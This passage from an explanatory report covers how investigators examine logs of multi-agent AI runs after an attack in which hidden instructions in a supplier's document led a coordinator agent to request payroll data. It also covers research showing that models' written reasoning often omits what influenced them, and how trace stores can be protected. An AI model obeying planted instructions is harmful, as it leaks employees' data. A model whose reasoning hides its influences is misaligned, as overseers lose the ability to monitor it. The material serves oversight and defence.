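Suppose the company has every span of the attacked supplier report, including all the text, and every entry is accurate. The trace shows that the coordinator read the supplier's document and then asked for payroll data. It does not show who wrote the hidden instructions or why. The supplier may have planted them, or someone may have broken into the supplier's systems first. The trace also doesn't show what people inside the company understood. If an employee approved the email, the log shows that the employee clicked a button, and perhaps what was on the screen. According to Zhao, no log can show what the approver understood.

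The trace also cannot show what the agents would have done without the hidden instructions, because it covers one run in which they were present. An investigator can get evidence on this by replaying the task with the instructions removed, as with the loops described earlier. But the answer is only statistical. If none of 20 clean replays reads the payroll table, the true rate could still be as high as

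1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14 percent

at 95 percent confidence. The replay may also differ from the original run in ways nobody intended, for example because the provider has updated the model or the database has changed.

An authorised action can still be inappropriate. If a personnel director is allowed to send salaries to the accountants and the agents follow every rule in doing so, a log of permissions will show nothing wrong, even if the accountants needed only the totals. Zhao gives the example of a policy that an agent must disclose no identifying information. No fixed set of log fields can establish whether the agent complied, so a person has to read the agent's report and know what it was for.

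### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a trace may include it. An investigator might hope to find a sentence such as "the document asks for payroll data, so I will add it". To test how far this text reflects what influenced a model, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint's influence.

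The result depends heavily on which text the researchers read. *Lie to Me* compares models' reasoning with their final answers, and the table lists the three models with the largest differences in that paper.

| Model | Mentioned the hint in its reasoning | Mentioned the hint in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

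These are extreme cases, but *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found the same pattern across a group of openly available models. The hint was mentioned in 87.5 percent of reasoning texts and 28.6 percent of answers, so a trace that keeps only final answers would lose most of these mentions.

The 87.5 percent figure for reasoning may overstate how often models acknowledge relying on a hint, because it comes from a keyword search and a model can mention a hint without saying that it relied on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured faithfulness at 69.7 percent with a language-model judge and at 82.6 percent with a method based partly on text patterns. Even at the higher score, the reasoning did not acknowledge the influence in about one case in six. Models also acknowledged social pressure, such as a user's stated opinion, less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. A 2025 Anthropic study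 found rates as low as 25 percent for some kinds of hint.

None of these tests used hijacked agents, so the rates don't apply directly to the supplier report. The results still suggest that the investigator has a strong lead to test by replay if the coordinator's reasoning names the document as the source of the payroll request. The document may have been the cause even if the reasoning never mentions it.

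Customers often cannot get a model's original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of May, OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text, and some of Anthropic's models left the reasoning out by default. Summarizing is another step that can lose details.

Written reasoning may also become less useful as models change. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that training with a reward that does not match what the developers wanted makes the reasoning harder to monitor. The paper lists latent reasoning, which a model does without writing it down, among other possible causes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold before anyone can rely on this kind of monitoring, and proposes that developers report an indicator for each.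 For a company investigating a trace, records of actions are firmer evidence than written reasoning.

### The trace as a target

Recording the text of a run creates a second copy of whatever the agents handled. If the company records tool results, the trace of the attacked supplier report contains the salaries. Tool arguments may contain passwords or access tokens. An intruder who reaches the trace store can also learn which tools exist, which tables hold valuable data, which accounts the agents use and which actions have raised alarms. The attackers in the Drift case searched customers' support records for passwords and keys, and attackers would have the same reason to search a store of recorded tool calls.

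Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* gives a reason to keep prompts out of general audit logs: an attacker who took over one administrator's account could otherwise collect company secrets and learn what employees were planning. Existing security frameworks offer limited help with data leakage. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks against nine groups of risks to multi-agent systems, on a three-point scale, and expected an average of at least 2. Data leakage averaged 1.34, the second-lowest score.

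Records also create legal exposure. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a log shows Copilot opened a file, even briefly, while looking for an answer, the other side in a lawsuit could demand that file.

A company can reduce these risks in several ways, each at some cost to detection.

| Protection | Effect on the stored trace | What detection loses |
|---|---|---|
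| Redaction | Sensitive text is gone | Any later check that needs the text |
| Hashing | Only a hash of each sensitive value remains | Comparison of similar values, or of parts of a value |
| Access limits | The full text remains, but few people can read it | Speed, and detectors without permission to read the text |
| Short retention | Older text is gone | Evidence of attacks discovered late |

Redaction can remove the evidence needed to detect an attack. A filter that replaces every email address with the word "email" makes the recipients in the harmless and attacked supplier reports identical. One that removes only the name before the @ sign would hide the individual and still let a rule recognise an outside domain. A company can also run its detectors before the filter and store the results, but investigators cannot later run new detectors on the text that was removed. Redaction also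 misses secrets in unexpected forms. A filter may recognise the standard format of an access token but overlook a password that a user typed in the middle of a sentence.

Hashing retains more information, so an investigator can still see from hashed addresses that two reports went to the same recipient, or that an agent has never written to an address before. But the hash of an address does not reveal its domain, so the software has to record separately whether the address belongs to the company. Similar texts also have unrelated hashes, which is why the classifiers described earlier lost so much accuracy without the text itself.

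An ordinary hash is weak protection for a value with few possibilities. If a company has 5,000 employees, anyone with the staff list can hash every name and see which one matches an entry. The same attack works on salaries, dates of birth and telephone numbers. A keyed hash prevents it as long as the key stays secret, so the company should keep the key away from the trace store.

Access limits preserve all the evidence. In the Microsoft software that Bertram describes, an investigator who lacks permission to read a prompt can still see that an employee used an AI application. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents of events by default and lets the operator disclose them one at a time, so an outside auditor could read the email call without seeing the salaries. Companies can also monitor the investigators. Redmond (2026), in *New Audit Events Capture User Access to Purview Solutions*,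 reports that Microsoft now logs who opens its compliance tools. But an automated detector that searches every prompt needs permission to read them all, which makes its account a valuable target. Access limits also don't protect the text from a court order.

The right retention period depends on how long attacks go unnoticed. OpenAI's email about the breach of the Medicare portal arrived 83 days after the event. If Services Australia had deleted the portal's logs after 30 days, its investigators would have had nothing to compare with OpenAI's account. Metadata such as names, times and permissions takes up less space than the full text and usually reveals less, so a company could keep the metadata for a year or more and the full text for a few weeks.

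The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and requires the companies that provide or use them to keep those logs for at least six months. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Deleting old text can conflict with a hash chain, because the auditor's program needs the text to recompute the hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorization service for agents, avoids this by chaining a hash of each text instead of the text. After the retention period, the service erases the encrypted text but keeps its hash, the decision and the place in the chain, and adds an entry recording the erasure. An auditor can still verify that the data agent made a query on a certain day and that the service allowed it, but nobody can read the query.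 If the erased text had few possible values, someone could still guess it from the hash, so such a chain also needs keyed hashes for short personal details.
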